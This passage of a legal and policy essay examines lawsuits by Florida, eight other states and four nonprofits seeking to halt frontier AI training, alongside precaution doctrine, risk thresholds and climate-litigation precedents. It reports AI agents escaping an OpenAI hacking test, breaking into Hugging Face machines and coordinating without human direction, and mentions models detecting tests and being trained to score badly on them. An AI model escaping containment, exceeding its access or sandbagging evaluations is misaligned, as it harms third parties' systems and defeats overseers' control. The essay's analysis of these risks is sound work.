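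A Florida appeal court rejected a similar use of nuisance law in 2001. Miami-Dade County wanted gun makers to redesign their products and change how they sold them. The judges called this an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts, and held that a company is not liable for a nuisance it does not control. OpenAI has much more control than a gun maker, because it runs ChatGPT itself and can change it or switch it off at any time. But the objection to regulating through the courts applies at least as strongly to AI as to guns.

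Geography is also a problem because OpenAI does not train a separate model for Florida, so a judge in Highlands County would be deciding what a Californian company may build for everyone. The judge could avoid this by forbidding only the release of new models in Florida. That would protect Floridians from a bad chatbot but not from an agent that escaped during tests in another state.

OpenAI tried to have a federal court hear the case, but in September a federal judge sent it back to state court. The judge ruled that federal courts had no jurisdiction over Florida's consumer protection claims, even though those claims relied partly on a federal children's privacy law (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). The request for a temporary injunction was still pending in mid-November.

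### OpenAI's pause in training

On 25 September, three days before Uthmeier filed the motion, OpenAI announced that it had paused training its most capable models. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. Hindustan Times repeated that statement in its November report on the nonprofits' suit but did not report whether training had resumed.

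OpenAI can argue that its pause means there is no emergency for a judge to address. Judges are usually sceptical of that argument, because a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again once the case is over. They generally want to be convinced that the conduct will not recur, but OpenAI has said it intends to resume, and it decides for itself when the safeguards are good enough.

Uthmeier could also cite the pause, because a company that has stopped training by choice cannot easily claim that a short court-ordered stop would ruin it. OpenAI could fairly reply that choosing when to resume is very different from needing someone else's approval.

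### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They belong to both major parties. Like Florida, they rely on consumer protection law and public nuisance, and most of their allegations concern young or vulnerable users. They also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026).

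This request is narrower than Florida's and addresses the danger of losing control more directly. But there is no accepted test of whether a model is aligned with human values, so a judge who granted it might unintentionally impose a ban. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response, which describes parental controls, reminders to take breaks and protections for different ages. Those measures would address much of the states' case, but not the part about self-improving models.

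Eight judges may well reach eight different results. Because OpenAI cannot easily follow different training rules in different states, the strictest order might in practice govern its work everywhere. The company would have good reason to appeal any such order as an attempt by one state to regulate conduct in the others.

Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach said "we are not going to hold our breath" for federal legislation, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. Pusateri, responding to Florida, had said that OpenAI wanted policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". His argument is self-serving but has some merit, because none of the nine states named another developer in these suits, so even a complete victory would leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue.

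### What changes when a state sues

When an attorney general sues a developer, the government is restraining it through a court instead of an agency. Because the state is acting for the public, it does not need to show the kind of personal injury that Hunt lacked. Florida's statutes let the attorney general sue in the state's name to end a public nuisance.

A state may also find it easier to get an order before trial. According to a federal court in Virginia, a claimant must usually show that it is likely to win at trial, that irreparable harm is likely without the order, that the balance of hardships favours it, and that the order would benefit the public (Docket Alarm, 2025). Uthmeier argues that Florida need only show a substantial likelihood of success, because the trade practices law expressly lets the state seek injunctions. California gives its public bodies a similar but smaller advantage.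 Its Supreme Court held in 1983 that when a government is likely to win a case under a law that provides for injunctions, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can try to rebut that presumption.

A private claimant in California who wants an order before trial must also normally guarantee to cover the defendant's losses if the order proves wrong. A halt at five of the world's richest companies could cost them billions of dollars, which no nonprofit could guarantee. Public bodies are exempt from this requirement. Without an early order, a private claimant might wait years for a trial while the companies released several more generations of models.

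But an attorney general can sue but has no duty to. Florida's complaint says that the office has wide discretion to decide what the public interest requires. Nobody could have forced Uthmeier to file it, and nobody can force other states' attorneys general to follow. Most of them are elected, which makes them answerable to voters but may also draw them towards issues that are easier to campaign on, such as harm to children, rather than the security of model weights.

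### The nonprofits' route through unfair competition

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed their suit in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They could not simply sue for public nuisance, because California lets private claimants do that only if the nuisance has injured them in some special way, and a catastrophe that threatens everyone does not meet that requirement.

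So the nonprofits invoked the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Judges read "unlawful" to include breaches of other laws, so a company that breaks almost any statute in the course of business also breaks this one. California defines public nuisance by statute and treats it as a crime, so a claim under the Unfair Competition Law can be based on it. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court let a private claimant sue a supermarket chain under this law for allegedly selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal law on cigarette sales gave private claimants no right to sue.

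The nonprofits would have to prove that developing these models harms public health or interferes with people's use of their property, and that this affects a considerable number of people. The interference must be substantial. It must also be unreasonable, which usually means that the harm outweighs the activity's social value. According to Boston 25 News, the plaintiffs count computer systems as property. That lets them rely on past break-ins by AI agents as well as possible future disasters. They would also need to show that each company is responsible for its part, because an attack by OpenAI's agents is not evidence of what Google's will do.

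Whether a company knew of the danger may also matter. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a nuisance judgment against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The nonprofits seem to have this kind of case in mind. They allege that the companies "know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems", according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The companies' public warnings make this allegation unusually easy to support.

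The California lead paint case is a good precedent for applying nuisance law to a product that was legal when companies sold it. Oklahoma's Supreme Court disagreed in 2021, when it threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and held that nuisance law does not extend to making and selling lawful products. OpenAI made much the same argument against Hunt. A San Francisco judge would look to the California decision first, but that case was about paint already on the walls of people's homes. The court made the companies pay to clean it up and did not stop anyone from developing new paint.

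### Lost money and reserved remedies

In 2004, California voters limited private suits under the Unfair Competition Law to claimants who have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models.

In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted this kind of injury in a case where a doctors' association had spent staff time helping members respond to an insurer's policy. The court's condition was that the spending not be just preparation for the lawsuit. Federal law is stricter. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose something. The nonprofits therefore benefit greatly from being in state court.

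Some of the four plaintiffs have a stronger claim to standing than others. The Alliance for Secure AI presumably planned to spend its money on AI risk anyway, so the companies can argue it diverted nothing. Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, can more plausibly say it had other plans for its money. One plaintiff with standing should be enough to keep the case going.

Under the Unfair Competition Law, only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties. Private claimants can obtain only an injunction and the return of money the defendant took from them. This limit matters little to the nonprofits, which mainly want the injunction. The companies' stronger argument is that suits to end a public nuisance are for public officials to bring, and that private groups should not use one statute to escape the limits of another. The plaintiffs' best answer is the cigarette case.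 But it came before the 2004 vote, which was a reaction against private suits of that kind, so the companies can ask judges to read the case narrowly.

### Harm that has not happened yet

The nonprofits do not think they should have to wait for a mass casualty event. The wording of the Unfair Competition Law helps them because it lets a judge restrain anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, which arguably includes a company that plans to train a new model. However, the plaintiffs still have to show that the planned practice would be unlawful.

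Judges have long been able to stop a nuisance before it does damage. In 1981 the Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order that closed a chemical waste site above an abandoned mine in the village of Wilsonville and made the owner dig up and remove the waste. The site had a state permit and had not yet poisoned anyone. But experts testified that the ground would probably sink and let the chemicals out, and the judges saw no reason to wait.

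A developer would point out that everyone in Wilsonville knew what the chemicals were and what they did to people, whereas nobody can examine a model that way before it is trained. The plaintiffs could reply that current models are the best available evidence about future ones, and that current models have already broken into other people's computers.

That reply could lead to a smaller remedy than the plaintiffs want. If the wrong they prove is that agents escaped from a test, a cautious judge would order better containment during tests and let the companies keep training new models. To get a freeze, the plaintiffs must persuade the judge that no containment would be good enough.

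### Whether the decision belongs to legislatures

OpenAI argued in Hawaii that the "political question" doctrine stops courts from deciding claims that raise "general policy grievances", according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Otake did not need to rule on this. Another federal judge had accepted the argument in 2007, in California's suit claiming that car makers' contribution to climate change was a public nuisance. The judge thought deciding how much carbon dioxide was unreasonable would require a policy choice that Congress and the president had not made. So even a state suing on behalf of its people can lose on this ground in federal court.

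The federal doctrine does not bind state courts, but California judges have a similar power. They may decline to hear an unfair competition claim if it would require them to settle a complicated question of economic policy or do an agency's work. In 2007 an appeals court refused for this reason to decide whether a group of nursing homes employed enough nurses, and left the question to the state's health department. California has no agency that decides which AI models are safe enough to train, so the nonprofits can argue that the court has no agency to defer to.

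The companies can also point out that California gave up SB 1047's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases before it enacted SB 53. A judge who imposed a freeze would go further than either bill. But the state's Supreme Court held in 1999 that a statute protects a company from the Unfair Competition Law only if it clearly permits the conduct or bars the claim. A statute doesn't permit conduct merely by failing to forbid it, and SB 53's reporting duties would be hard to read as permission for developers to train whatever they like.

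The plaintiffs have the stronger argument on the text of the law. But the practical objection remains, because a trial judge would have to weigh the future value of AI against its dangers with no staff and only the two sides' experts to help. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen describes the task more modestly, as asking the court to "apply existing law". That is accurate, but existing law requires the court to decide whether conduct is unreasonable, which involves most of the same policy dispute.

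Companies would raise free speech defences too, and these would be stronger against an order that depended on what a model says.

### Writing an order that a judge can enforce

A company must be able to tell from an injunction what it may not do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *People of the State of California v. Chiquita Canyon, LLC* describes a brief in which the business group made this point about a landfill, arguing that federal rules require a preliminary injunction to identify the specific conduct it restrains. State courts have similar requirements, partly because a judge can hold people who disobey in contempt and fine or even imprison them.

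Accounts differ on what order the plaintiffs in the San Francisco case want. An Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News says they want to stop the five companies from developing or deploying "new AI models". The plaintiffs' press release describes a freeze on "increasingly advanced" models that can escape human control. Common Dreams describes a halt until guardrails are in place. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* explains that existing chatbots would stay available in any case.

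A ban on all new models would be the easiest to understand, but it would also forbid small models that endanger nobody and might forbid a new version that repaired a security flaw. A ban on more capable models would be better targeted, but the judge would need a way to measure capability. Computing power is fairly easy to check, but it has the same weakness here as in the statutes' thresholds. Test scores are closer to what matters, but a company could train a model to do badly on the chosen tests. Even Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about whether perplexity would work as a measure.

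Florida's proposal avoids this difficulty by letting outsiders approve each model. Someone would have to choose the outsiders and set the standard they apply. If OpenAI chose them, the order might achieve little. If the judge chose them, the outsiders would be running a licensing system that no legislature had designed, although OpenAI could at least bring disputes back to the judge.

To enforce any of these orders, courts would need to see inside the companies, because training happens in data centres that outsiders cannot observe. Judges have some experience with this, having appointed monitors to supervise prisons, police departments and polluting factories, sometimes for decades. A monitor for frontier AI would need engineers, access to the companies' records and a way to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. The companies would probably have to pay for all the monitoring.

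## How likely and how near must the danger be?

People who disagree about a government's duty to restrain AI developers often disagree about how likely and how near a disaster must be before that duty begins. Hardly anyone thinks a government may let a company release a model that is certain to kill thousands of people, or that it must act on a danger nobody can explain. Frontier AI lies somewhere in between. A judge who appoints a monitor for an AI company has already decided that the company is dangerous enough to need one, but lawmakers and officials face that decision earlier, usually with less evidence.

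### What precaution requires

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 UN conference on the environment and development. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, Principle 15 bars states from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

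Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration says governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A government can still refuse to act because a measure costs too much or would not work, and it can choose a weak measure over a strong one. The principle also sets no minimum probability of harm. If it applied to AI, one state could require safety tests for frontier models, another could ban their training, and both could claim to be following it.

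Some versions of the precautionary principle are much stricter. Under the UN General Assembly's World Charter for Nature (1982), activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. A 1998 statement by scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin, would place the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Neither text binds states, but either rule would stop frontier AI development at once, because developers admit that they do not fully understand their own models.

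Druzin and colleagues describe how EU judges have gone further than most in turning precaution into ordinary law. In *Artegodan* (2002), a case about slimming drugs, they held that the precautionary principle protects health and consumer safety as well as the environment, and that authorities must put those interests before economic ones. The drug makers still won, partly because the European Commission had no new evidence against their products. In *Pillbox 38* (2016), a seller of e-cigarettes challenged new EU restrictions. The Court of Justice upheld them and said that lawmakers had to act once they learned of serious scientific information alleging that a fairly new product might endanger health. Someone who wanted the EU to do more about AI could quote that remark, although the judges made it while explaining why lawmakers were allowed to adopt restrictions they had already passed.

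Most cases on precaution arise when a company sues over a restriction. The judges then have to decide only whether uncertainty permits the government to act, and they give governments wide latitude. The Court of Justice has accepted restrictions when studies were too inconclusive to establish whether a risk existed. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body held that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion if it comes from qualified and respected sources. A government that restricted a frontier model because a minority of researchers had warned about it could defend itself well under these rulings.

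A citizen who sues a government for failing to act needs a principle that requires action, and lawyers disagree about whether one exists. In academic writing, James Crawford of the International Court of Justice described precaution as a justification for regulating, while his fellow judge Antônio Cançado Trindade thought it could also be an obligation. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but precaution's status outside environmental law is still disputed.

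American officials have mostly rejected a universal precautionary principle, and one of them, John Graham, compared it to a unicorn. But Congress has written precaution into particular statutes. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency to set its main air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1980 a federal appeals court held that the agency could set a standard for lead without showing a medical consensus that the effects were clearly harmful. Congress could impose a similar duty for AI without settling what international law requires.

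### Sunstein's objection and his exception

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the principle's most influential critic, argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that precaution, taken strictly, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. Applied to AI, a strict rule against creating risks would forbid training more capable models, because of their dangers, and would also forbid halting that training, because a halt might delay a medicine or leave software flaws unrepaired.

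Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they look at one risk at a time. They also mind losses more than missed gains, and they judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is memorable, so it may get more weight than it deserves. Relying on examples could also make people too calm, since they have no AI catastrophe to remember.

Sunstein makes an exception for the worst dangers, and *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) gives three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. Sometimes nobody can say how probable the worst outcome is. McGinnis, who opposes regulating AI for existential risk, relies on Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005), but Druzin and colleagues point out that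 the same book recommends a large margin of safety against catastrophes of unknown probability.

In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) develops the last of these grounds and applies it to AI. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can attach probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Under uncertainty, a regulator might follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein finds this most sensible when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's and avoiding it means giving up little.

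AI may well meet the first condition, but the second is doubtful, because Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health and safety. He notes that earlier writers used maximin to argue against nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and that these examples now look badly out of date. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

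The conclusion depends on the measure a government is considering. Testing models before release is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent, so the case for it holds on almost any estimate of how likely that harm is. A long halt might be a much larger burden, and Sunstein offers no rule for such cases and says they require judgment.

### A 2% chance over three years

Suppose independent evaluators examine a new model and estimate a 2% chance that it will contribute to more than 50 deaths over the next three years. They explain that the model could give expert-level help with a pathogen to an amateur, though nobody knows who the victims would be. They send their report to the company and the government.

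Sunstein gives a 2% chance of catastrophic harm as an example of a known risk. Officials who trusted that estimate could weigh costs against benefits as usual. At $13 million per life saved, close to the figure the US transport department has used, a catastrophe that killed 50 people would count as a $650 million loss, and a 2% chance of it as a $13 million loss. A frontier developer could easily spend $13 million on safeguards, but an expected loss of that size would not come close to justifying a halt.

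But "more than 50" has no upper limit. If the disaster were an epidemic that killed a million people, the same 2% chance would mean 20,000 expected deaths and an expected loss of $260 billion. So the evaluators should also estimate how many people would die, although the thresholds in recent American laws and bills do not depend on that number.

The evaluators might be able to say only that the probability is between 0.1% and 20%. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty, and recommends adopting any measure whose benefits exceed its costs even at the lowest probability in the range. A 0.1% chance of the million-death epidemic is still an expected loss of $13 billion.

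Legal tests rarely work with such figures. The result usually depends on an adjective:

| Test | Deciding words | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| *Osman* | "Real and immediate" risk to an identified person | No duty to act |
| Dangerous-activities cases | Known danger; "real and imminent" risk if nobody has died | Duty to assess and regulate, probably not to halt |
| General Comment 36 | "Reasonably foreseeable" threat | Duty to take reasonable measures |
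| California's SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material" risk | Company must address the risk in its safety framework |
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | "Foreseeable and imminent" risk | Unclear |
| Nuisance injunction | Harm that is "highly probable" | Probably no order |

The *Osman* test fails here mainly because nobody can identify the victims in advance. *Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* cites a 2015 ruling about the murder of a lawyer for a pro-Kurdish party in Turkey, at a time when unknown killers were attacking Kurdish leaders. The European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had not breached their duty to protect the lawyer, because they did not know that this particular person was in danger. People who might one day catch an engineered disease would have an even weaker claim. The Court's *Guide on Article 2 of the Convention* (2025) adds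 that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities.

In the cases on dangerous activities, the state needs to know only about the general danger, which it would learn from the evaluators' report. Officials who avoided asking for such a report would not necessarily protect the state from liability. After a child drowned in a water-filled pit on a Turkish building site, the government argued that it could not have foreseen the accident because work had only just begun. The judges answered that the authorities had issued the building permit. A government that registered frontier developers would likewise find it harder to plead ignorance.

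A low probability of harm can still help a government defend its decision to accept a risk. In *Mastromatteo v. Italy* (2002), prisoners on leave had killed a passer-by. The judges examined the Italian leave scheme as a whole and approved it, partly because statistics showed that prisoners in it committed very few crimes. A government could cite this case to defend accepting a 2% risk. But nobody has comparable records for a new AI model, and a model might contribute to an epidemic, which would do far more harm than a prisoner on leave could.

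If nobody has died, the claimant must also show a "real and imminent" risk. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Campania waste case, the Court required a threat that was serious, genuine and "sufficiently ascertainable". *Fault, knowledge and risk* argued in 2020 that the Convention's duties follow the logic of prevention, which covers dangers the state knows or should know about, rather than precaution. Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR’s Role in Environmental Matters*, reads *Cannavacciuolo* as applying the precautionary principle, and quotes the Court's finding that scientific uncertainty about a particular applicant's health "cannot negate the existence of a protective duty".

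That gives only limited help to someone bringing a claim over AI. Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025) explains that the judges considered what the Italian authorities could have known at the time, and accepted evidence about the population as a whole. Epidemiologists had found more disease and early death among people living near the waste. Nobody can collect such evidence about an epidemic that has not happened, so a government could argue that the AI risk is not "sufficiently ascertainable". It would have more trouble explaining why it had not tried to assess the risk, since the Court treated a comprehensive assessment as Italy's primary obligation.

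General Comment 36 does not require a threat to be imminent, and a written warning that describes how people might die makes the threat foreseeable. The state would then have to take reasonable measures against it, and could say it had done so if it required tests and safeguards.

Under SB 53 the company might argue that a 2% risk is not "material". That argument would be weak if thousands of people could die, but whether it succeeds matters little, because California could not halt the model either way.

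The AEGIS draft leaves open whether the risk or the attack must be "imminent". If the risk must be imminent, a judge could suspend the model on the day of its release, provided a 2% risk was high enough. If the attack must be imminent, the judge would have to wait until somebody was nearly ready to carry one out, and by then the attacker would already have the instructions.

The nuisance claim requires the highest probability of harm. In the Wilsonville case, about chemical waste above an old mine, the Illinois judges followed a rule that harm must be highly probable before a court stops an activity that has not yet caused any. A 2% chance would fall far short. Justice Ryan agreed with the result but thought the rule too strict, and wanted courts to accept a lower probability when the possible harm is severe. German judges took the same approach in the collider case. This seems the better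 rule for catastrophes, because a court that insists on high probability will allow almost any gamble with a large number of lives.

Several of these results would change if the evaluators wrote that an attacker had chosen a particular town and would strike next week, even if they still put the chance of success at 2%. A legislature could make the law depend less on adjectives by setting a numerical threshold, such as a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths. Companies would then have a strong incentive to produce estimates just below the threshold, so somebody else would have to make the estimates.

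### What researchers and executives believe

Real estimates are much rougher than the 2% in the example. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They also say these respondents put the odds of extinction at 10% or higher, but that figure seems to come from a different survey in their footnotes, since the first survey covered only whether such a catastrophe was plausible.

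In October 2023, a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues drew answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 15% of the people contacted replied. Expertise in building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society, and both surveys are older than the models that escaped in 2026. The surveys show that concern is common among researchers, but they are poor evidence of the actual odds.

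Some executives have given higher figures. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly, and Elon Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% to 20% in 2024. Neither explained how he reached his number or gave a time period, and the outcome Amodei described could go "badly" without anyone dying. A lawyer could use such remarks to show that a company knew of a danger, but they are weak evidence of how large the danger was.

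In a September 2026 statement, Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" but gave no probability, according to WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026). Christiano also did not think OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Florida's attorney general later put the statement before a court. For a claimant who must prove imminence, its timeframe is more useful than an undated probability.

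The second International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts published in February 2026, reviews published research and gives no overall probability of catastrophe. It found that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It also found that experts disagreed widely about loss of control, and that AI systems at the time, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face, lacked the abilities needed for it but were improving.

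### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped while OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking skills with their safeguards reduced. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July. The agents also shared information and coordinated with each other without human direction.

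OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and announced the incident on 21 July. It called the episode a "warning shot" in its technical report, published on 26 August. The company said the incident had not affected its customers' data and that the test conditions differed from those in which it normally runs its products. According to WUSF, Florida's attorney general has also cited an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government health care system.

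The July incident shows that a leading developer can lose control of where its models act and take days to notice. It is weaker evidence that a model would set out to harm people, because the agents hacked while OpenAI was testing their ability to hack. It provides almost no evidence about pathogens. But no developer or government can now call another escape unforeseeable, which matters under every test that depends on foreseeability.

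### The sceptics' reading

Some critics deny that there is much to foresee. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said that California's SB 1047 would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about machines running amok. McGinnis wants to postpone regulation aimed at existential risk until regulators know more. Delay has some merit because research can turn an unknown probability into a known one, but it works less well if companies release several generations of models in the meantime.

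Other sceptics think talk of extinction serves the industry. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives instead point to future disasters. Kayser-Bril argues that this makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and makes it seem that only the companies can manage what they create. In March 2023 some executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. Later that year the president of the European Commission repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules.

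The charge is plausible, but Kayser-Bril infers the motive largely from who benefited, and a company can also profit from a true warning. If the companies issued their warnings to avoid regulation, the tactic has worked less well recently, because Florida and the nonprofits in San Francisco are quoting those warnings in lawsuits to stop new models. And most of the researchers in the 2023 survey do not run AI companies. It makes sense to give executives' statements, even reassuring ones, little weight as evidence of the odds and to rely more on tests by outsiders.

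These sceptics do not all want the same policy. Castro thinks estimates of extinction risk have no empirical basis and worries about slowing AI down. Kayser-Bril complains that fear of the future has weakened rules on harms people already suffer. A government could accept Kayser-Bril's criticism and regulate AI companies more strictly than it does now.

### Findings that would move each side

Waiting three years would reveal little about whether the evaluators' 2% estimate is right. If it is, there is a 98% chance that the disaster won't happen in that time, so its absence would barely distinguish a 2% risk from no risk at all. Someone would have to watch about 150 equally dangerous models for three years each to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such disaster, assuming the risks are independent. People can learn much more from experiments and smaller accidents, with less harm.

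To test whether a model would help amateurs make biological weapons, researchers could give them a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty. Half would use the model with its safeguards off, and the others would use only the internet. If the first group did much better, the danger would be hard to dismiss as speculative. If it did no better, both the researchers and people who fear this use of AI ought to lower their estimate of the danger from that model. A second trial with the safeguards on would show how much protection they give.

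Loss of control is harder to test. Sceptics should take it more seriously if an agent escaped during ordinary use, with normal safeguards, and then resisted attempts to shut it down. People who worry about it should be reassured by a control method that outsiders could check and that kept working on models more capable than those it was developed on. A long run of good test results would be less reassuring, because the International AI Safety Report found that models were increasingly able to detect when they were being tested.

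Even if people agreed on the probability, they would still disagree about whether the risk was acceptable. Someone who expects the next models to cure common cancers might accept a 2% chance of an epidemic, while someone who expects them mainly to replace office workers would not. Evaluators cannot determine from laboratory tests how much risk a government should let its people bear for benefits that are also uncertain.

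## What happens when a court orders a government to act?

If tests cannot determine how much risk people should bear, somebody has to decide. Lawyers disagree about whether a judge may overrule a government that has decided to do nothing. Climate litigation is the best evidence of what happens when judges try. Campaigners in many countries have asked courts to make governments restrain private polluters, and some have won. A few of those rulings are old enough for us to see what the governments did next.

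### A Dutch target met mostly by luck

In November 2012 Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, asked the prime minister to cut national greenhouse gas emissions to 40% below their 1990 level by 2020. The government refused, and Urgenda sued. According to the Supreme Court of the Netherlands' *Dutch State to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by 25%* (2019), both sides accepted that emissions had to fall quickly and eventually stop almost completely, and disagreed only about the speed. The government was working towards an EU target of 20% and forecast a cut of at most 17%. Climate scientists and negotiators considered 25% to 40% necessary for developed countries, according to ELAW, a network of environmental lawyers, in its summary of the first ruling.

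In June 2015, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25%, based on its duty of care in tort law. The Supreme Court upheld the order in December 2019 but based it on the rights to life and to private and family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The Dutch constitution requires judges to apply those rights directly. The judges let the government choose how to make the cut.

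Dutch emissions in 2020 were 25.5% below the 1990 level, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Urgenda reduction target for GHG emissions achieved in 2020* (2022). But the pandemic had kept people at home, and cheap gas had displaced coal in power stations. Urgenda's own director attributed the result to coincidence, "Not because of policy", according to NL Times' *Court-ordered climate goal reached*. Emissions rose in 2021, to about 24% below the 1990 level.

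In *The Contribution of Urgenda to the Mitigation of Climate Change*, the law professor Benoit Mayer (2023) estimates that the measures the government took to comply with the ruling reduced emissions in 2020 by about 1.3 million tonnes, or 0.6% of the 1990 level. Nearly all of that reduction came from closing one coal plant five years early. The 2015 order was enforceable immediately, but the government took no measures until 2019. It could have done more if it had started sooner.

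On these figures, emissions would have fallen by about 24.9% without the ruling, so the ruling may have been just enough to bring the Netherlands to 25%. The margin is too small to be sure. Because measurements of national emissions are uncertain, Mayer puts the chance that the country really reached 25% at only 69%.

Some of the measures also moved emissions abroad. The government extended a tax on waste disposal to imported waste, so some British waste that Dutch plants would have burned for energy went into landfill in Britain, where it gives off methane. Mayer concludes that the ruling will slightly increase global emissions over the decade. This conclusion is much less secure than the finding that the direct benefit was small, because the ruling would reduce global emissions if the tax did only a little less damage than Mayer assumes.

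International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* gives a more favourable assessment. It lists the judgment as implemented and credits it with adding pressure for the 2019 climate law and national climate agreement, both already under way. Nobody can measure that pressure the way they can measure a coal plant's emissions, so Mayer's figures may understate what Urgenda achieved.

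### A judgment that the Swiss parliament rejected

The KlimaSeniorinnen are an association of older Swiss women who argue that heatwaves endanger them in particular. They petitioned their government for stronger climate policy in November 2016, and Swiss courts then dismissed their case without considering whether the existing policy was adequate.

On 9 April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life, according to the court's press release, *Judgment Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024). The judges also found unanimously that the Swiss courts should have heard the association, Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz. They criticised Switzerland for missing its 2020 emissions target and for failing to quantify how much it could still emit, through a carbon budget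 or otherwise. But they prescribed no target or particular measures, and their only specific order was for Switzerland to pay €80,000 in costs.

Both houses of the Swiss parliament objected to the European Court of Human Rights' climate ruling. Farge reports in *Swiss parliament snubs European court climate ruling* that the lower house voted 111 to 72 in June 2024 for a non-binding motion accusing the Court of "judicial activism" and stating that there was no reason for further action. The government took much the same position in August, although it paid the costs and kept reporting to Strasbourg. According to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*, the laws the government cited as proof of compliance were not a response to the judgment. Parliament had passed the most important one, a revised act on carbon dioxide, about three weeks before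 the Court ruled.

The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's member states, supervises compliance. In its September decision, *H46-37 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), the Committee welcomed the new laws and noted that Switzerland had now quantified its future emissions using a method of its own choosing. It also invited Switzerland to consider creating an independent body to monitor its climate policy, but Switzerland declined.

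On 4 December 2026 the Committee announced that it was keeping the case open. Boursorama's *La Suisse à nouveau épinglée pour inaction climatique*, an AFP story, reports that the Committee saw "certain risks" of Switzerland missing its 2030 targets, asked for more information and will return to the case by December 2027. The Swiss government said it would analyse the decision. The Committee can keep asking for information and, in extreme cases, refer a state back to the Court, but it cannot write a Swiss carbon budget itself.

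### A constitutional right in Montana

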